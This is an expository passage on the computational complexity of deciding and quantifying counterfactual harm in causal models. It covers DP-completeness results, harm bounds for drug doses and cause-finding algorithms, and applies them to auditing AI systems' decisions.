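To decide whether an event harmed someone, a computer has to search for a better outcome by replacing the event with an alternative and holding a set of other variables at their actual values. In the model of Batman's heart attack, there are eight sets to try, because we can hold fixed any combination of *C*, *S* and *K*. Without the heart attack, Batman survives only if we hold fixed {*K*} or {*C*, *K*}. Each additional variable doubles the number of sets, so 30 variables give more than a billion.

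Checking an event that consists of several variables takes more searching. An event with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,023 alternatives. The computer also has to check AC3, the condition that no smaller part of the event would have been enough.

### Deciding whether there was harm

The first theorem implies that no shortcut avoids this search in general, unless one also exists for a large class of other hard problems. The theorem states that, given a model, a context and an event *X* = *x*, deciding whether *X* = *x* harms a person is DP-complete. The same holds for strict harm.

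A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if someone with the right hint can quickly confirm a "yes", and in co-NP if they can do the same for a "no". "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is in DP if its answer is "yes" exactly when the answers to an NP question and a co-NP question are both "yes". It is DP-complete if we can also quickly translate every other problem in DP into it.

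Deciding whether an event caused harm combines an NP question with a co-NP question. The NP question is whether the actual outcome is below the default and some alternative, with some set of variables frozen, gives a better outcome. We can check a proposed alternative and set by solving the equations once. The co-NP question is whether the event is minimal, as AC3 requires. A smaller part of the event that meets the same conditions would show that it is not. An event with a single variable satisfies AC3 automatically, so only the NP question remains.

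To show that harm is as hard as anything in DP, Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's earlier proof that deciding actual causation is DP-complete. They turn any question about causation into one about harm:

1. Take a causal model without utilities, and suppose we want to know whether *X* = *x* caused some event in it.
2. Add an outcome variable *O* that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
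3. Set *u*(*O* = 1) = 0, *u*(*O* = 0) = 1 and *d* = 1.

The event happened, so the actual utility is 0 and H1 holds. H2 holds exactly when *X* = *x* caused the event. H3 also holds, because no outcome is worse than 0. A fast test for harm would therefore also be a fast test for causation. Utilities and defaults add almost nothing to the computing time.

### Computing the amount

According to the second theorem, computing the quantitative harm of an event in a given context is FP^NP[log n]-complete. This class contains the functions computable in polynomial time with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. The computation may ask the oracle only O(log *n*) questions for an input of size *n*.

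We need so few questions because we can use a binary search. The amount of harm depends on the contrast outcome, so there are at most as many possible amounts as values of *O*. We list them in order, ask whether the harm is at least the middle one, and discard half the list. Suppose Alice has $5 and tips $1, and the default is a $20 tip. If tips are in whole dollars, the possible amounts of harm are 0, 0.01 and so on up to 0.19.

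| Question to the oracle | Answer | Amounts left |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm at least 0.10? | No | 0 to 0.09 |
| Is it at least 0.05? | No | 0 to 0.04 |
| Is it at least 0.03? | Yes | 0.03 and 0.04 |
| Is it at least 0.04? | Yes | 0.04 |

To answer each question, the oracle has to consider both the alternatives and the variables to freeze. The printed proof mentions only the alternatives, which seems to be an oversight.

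For the other half of the theorem, Beckers and colleagues start from a problem they call MAXSAT, which is to find the largest number of variables that can be true while a given logical formula is true. The answer is −1 if the formula can't be true. Their printed translation of this problem into harm has two flaws. It treats all the formula's variables as one large event, which AC3 usually rules out, and it requires another variable to be 1 although that variable's equation keeps it at 0.

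The following version avoids both. Let *X* be 0 in the actual context, and let each of the formula's variables *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ copy *X*. If *X* = 1 and the formula is true, *O* is the number of these variables that equal 1. Otherwise *O* is −1. The utility is *O*, and the default utility is *n* + 1. When we switch *X* to 1, every *A*ᵢ becomes 1 except those we hold at their actual value of 0. Choosing which variables to hold therefore means choosing which to make false, and the harm of *X* = 0 is the answer to the puzzle plus 1. For example, if the formula is "not both *A*₁ and *A*₂", we hold one of them at 0, *O* rises from −1 to 1, and the harm is 2.

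The event here is a single yes-or-no variable with only one alternative, so all the difficulty comes from choosing what to hold fixed.

### When the search is short

Beckers and colleagues do not expect these results to matter much in practice. They note that many models of interest are small, and they suspect that large policy models have symmetries that shorten the search. If but-for causation is enough, the computer only has to try the alternative actions, without holding any variables fixed. For a single yes-or-no action, it solves the equations once more, however many variables the model has.

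But-for causation would also remove some of the definition's worst results, such as the car choosing a collision over a hard fence, but it would lose the desired result for Batman's heart attack. Someone could run the but-for test first and search for variables to freeze only when it finds no harm. This would determine more quickly whether there was harm, but it wouldn't settle how much, because freezing a variable can reveal a better contrast.

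Both theorems concern a single known context. A model with 30 independent yes-or-no background variables has over a billion contexts, and computing expected harm exactly could mean solving the equations in each of them, even with but-for causation. We can estimate expected harm from a random sample of contexts, but the sample may miss a rare catastrophe. This is a practical concern for the proposal to write the definition into an AI system's safety specification, because such a system might have to assess every option before it acts.

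### Doses and other continuous actions

Beckers and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each endogenous variable has finitely many values. This assumption is awkward for choosing a drug dose from trial data, the application that Richens and colleagues work out in most detail, because a dose can take any value within a range.

Their measure suits the task because it can have a closed form, meaning that we can calculate it from a formula without a search. Suppose that a dose improves patients' utility, compared with no drug, by an amount that varies between patients and has a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The expected harm is then

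*s* φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Multiplying Alice's investment by 20, for instance, changes her return by an amount with a mean and standard deviation of $1,900. The formula gives 1,900 × (0.242 − 0.159), or about $158, which is the expected harm we met earlier.

With doses, a small loss of average effect can avoid most of the harm. Here are two invented doses:

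| | Mean improvement | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher dose | 10 | 6 | 0.119 |
| Lower dose | 9.8 | 4 | 0.009 |

The lower dose is 2% less effective on average but does about 92% less harm, because far fewer patients end up worse off than without the drug. The decision rule in *Counterfactual harm* selects it when the harm aversion *λ* is above about 1.8. Richens, Beard and Thompson likewise report that, in their dose-response model, choosing the dose with the largest average effect does unnecessary harm, and their rule finds significantly less harmful doses without sacrificing efficacy.

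The closed form makes the harm easy to compute, but it depends on *s*, the spread of the drug's effect between patients. We cannot determine *s* from a trial alone, so we need an assumption about how individuals respond.

The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern formula does not require a finite list of actions, although some details have to change without one. Suppose a car would crash on a particular trip at any speed of at least 90% of the limit. The outcome improves as the speed approaches 90% from below, so there is no best alternative, and we have to replace the largest harm with the smallest number that no harm exceeds. If the background variables are continuous too, each context has probability 0. Expected harm then becomes an integral, but the weighted version, which applies *w* to each context's probability separately, gives 0 whenever *w*(0) = 0, a problem the rank-dependent formula avoids.

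The other response is to use a coarser model. Beckers and colleagues do this in their driverless car example, which allows only two speeds, though they note that a realistic model would use a continuous variable. A coarser model is often sensible, but the choice of values can change the verdict. Suppose a patient's utility is 1 at a dose of 20 mg and falls by 0.01 for each milligram above or below that. A doctor prescribes 15 mg, which gives a utility of 0.95.

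| Doses in the model | Best alternative | Harm, *d* = 1 | Harm, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg and 30 mg | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Every dose from 0 to 30 mg | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

With a default utility of 1 and a continuous range of doses, every dose except exactly 20 mg harms this patient. That seems too strict, since no doctor could be expected to hit the ideal dose exactly. With a default of 0.9, any dose from 10 to 30 mg is harmless. The definition therefore works better for continuous actions if we set the default at the utility of a good response rather than a perfect one.

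### Searching for causes in practice

Woydt and colleagues present the first algorithm guaranteed to find every actual cause of an event under Halpern's 2015 test. It starts from the outcome and works backwards through the equations to find every combination of values that would have prevented it. It then goes through sets of earlier variables and tries each way of dividing a set into a possible cause and facts to hold fixed. Each of the outcome's *a* ancestors can be part of the cause, held fixed or left alone, so there are up to 3^*a* cases to check, or about 4.8 million for 14 ancestors. If we limit the size of the sets, the number of cases grows only polynomially.

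The program can rule out many sets before dividing them. In tests on random models with at least ten yes-or-no variables and many connections, this shortcut and a related one removed over 97% of the sets on average. At 15 variables, the average running time ranged from 0.3 seconds for sparsely connected models to about 13 minutes for densely connected ones. At 16, the program ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte machine, and each further variable doubles the number of combinations it has to store.

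Woydt and colleagues name harm as a use for the algorithm, but it does not compute harm itself. We could adapt it to find the causes of the outcome not being better by at least some amount *h*, with utilities capped at the default. An event did at least *h* of harm if it is among those causes, so a binary search over *h* gives the amount of harm. This takes more computation than necessary, because the algorithm finds all the causes and we usually want to know about only one event.

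*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies the same causal test to accidents involving groups of AI systems and robots. Its search takes 0.92 seconds with eight possible causes, 15 seconds with twelve and 62 seconds with fourteen. It relies on the operator to declare which outcome counts as bad, rather than on either definition of harm. The system then works out which agents caused that outcome and whether they breached a duty, and it counts an agent as culpable only if both are true.

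This is close to the division that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern want between harm and blame, and it lets the auditor clear someone who was involved in an accident but followed the rules. Culpability then depends heavily on the duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, culpability changed in about 70% of cases.

### What an AI system expects its decisions to do

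*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* applies the Richens–Beard–Thompson measure of harm, with a utility of either 0 or 1, to the causal model that best represents an AI system's decisions. The resulting "harm gap" is the probability, according to that model, that a decision turns out badly when a baseline decision would have turned out well. Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask how much an observer can learn about this probability from the system's decisions and their outcomes.

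They assume that the system's model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it. Let *p*₁ be the probability of a good outcome after the decision and *p*₀ the probability after the baseline. The harm gap must then lie between

max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) and min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁).

The bounds in the paper have *p*₁ where they should have 1 − *p*₁. The printed bounds give a harm of 1 when both decisions always succeed, although the harm in that case is 0.

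For treatments 1 and 2, these bounds are 0 and 0.2, the same as the death rates gave earlier. Someone who watched an AI system prescribe either treatment therefore could not tell whether its model implied that the treatment harmed nobody or a fifth of all patients. The bounds are more useful when a decision nearly always succeeds, because a success rate of 99% limits the harm to 1%. Behaviour reveals even less about fairness, since the paper proves that observing a system's behaviour can never rule out that its decisions are perfectly fair according to its model.

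### Testing the definitions on people

Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that they support their view of the default mainly by showing that it fits intuitions about examples. They call for empirical work on what determines the default, the weighting function and the penalty for singling out a group.

We can learn only part of this from choices between gambles, like those in the experiments by Rigoli and colleagues. Suppose someone's default is $20, and we offer either $20 for certain or a coin toss between $20 and $40. Neither option does any harm, so a person who only minimised harm would be indifferent, but almost anyone would take the coin toss. A theory of what people choose must therefore also include the utility of outcomes above the default.

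Asking people about harm and varying one detail at a time would be more direct. For example, an experimenter could tell only some participants that treatment 2 clears the disease even in the patients it kills. This detail changes the harm of treatment 1 under the Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition but not under the rival one.

Another experiment could test the claim that people who deny that Batman harmed Robin are confusing harm with blame. In one version, Batman decides to keep his golf clubs and Eve robs Robin. In the other, Batman wants to give Robin the clubs, but the lock on his car jams and Eve still robs Robin. If people say that the jammed lock harmed Robin but Batman's decision did not, they are probably thinking about blame. If they say that neither harmed him, the definition has a problem that distinguishing harm from blame cannot solve.
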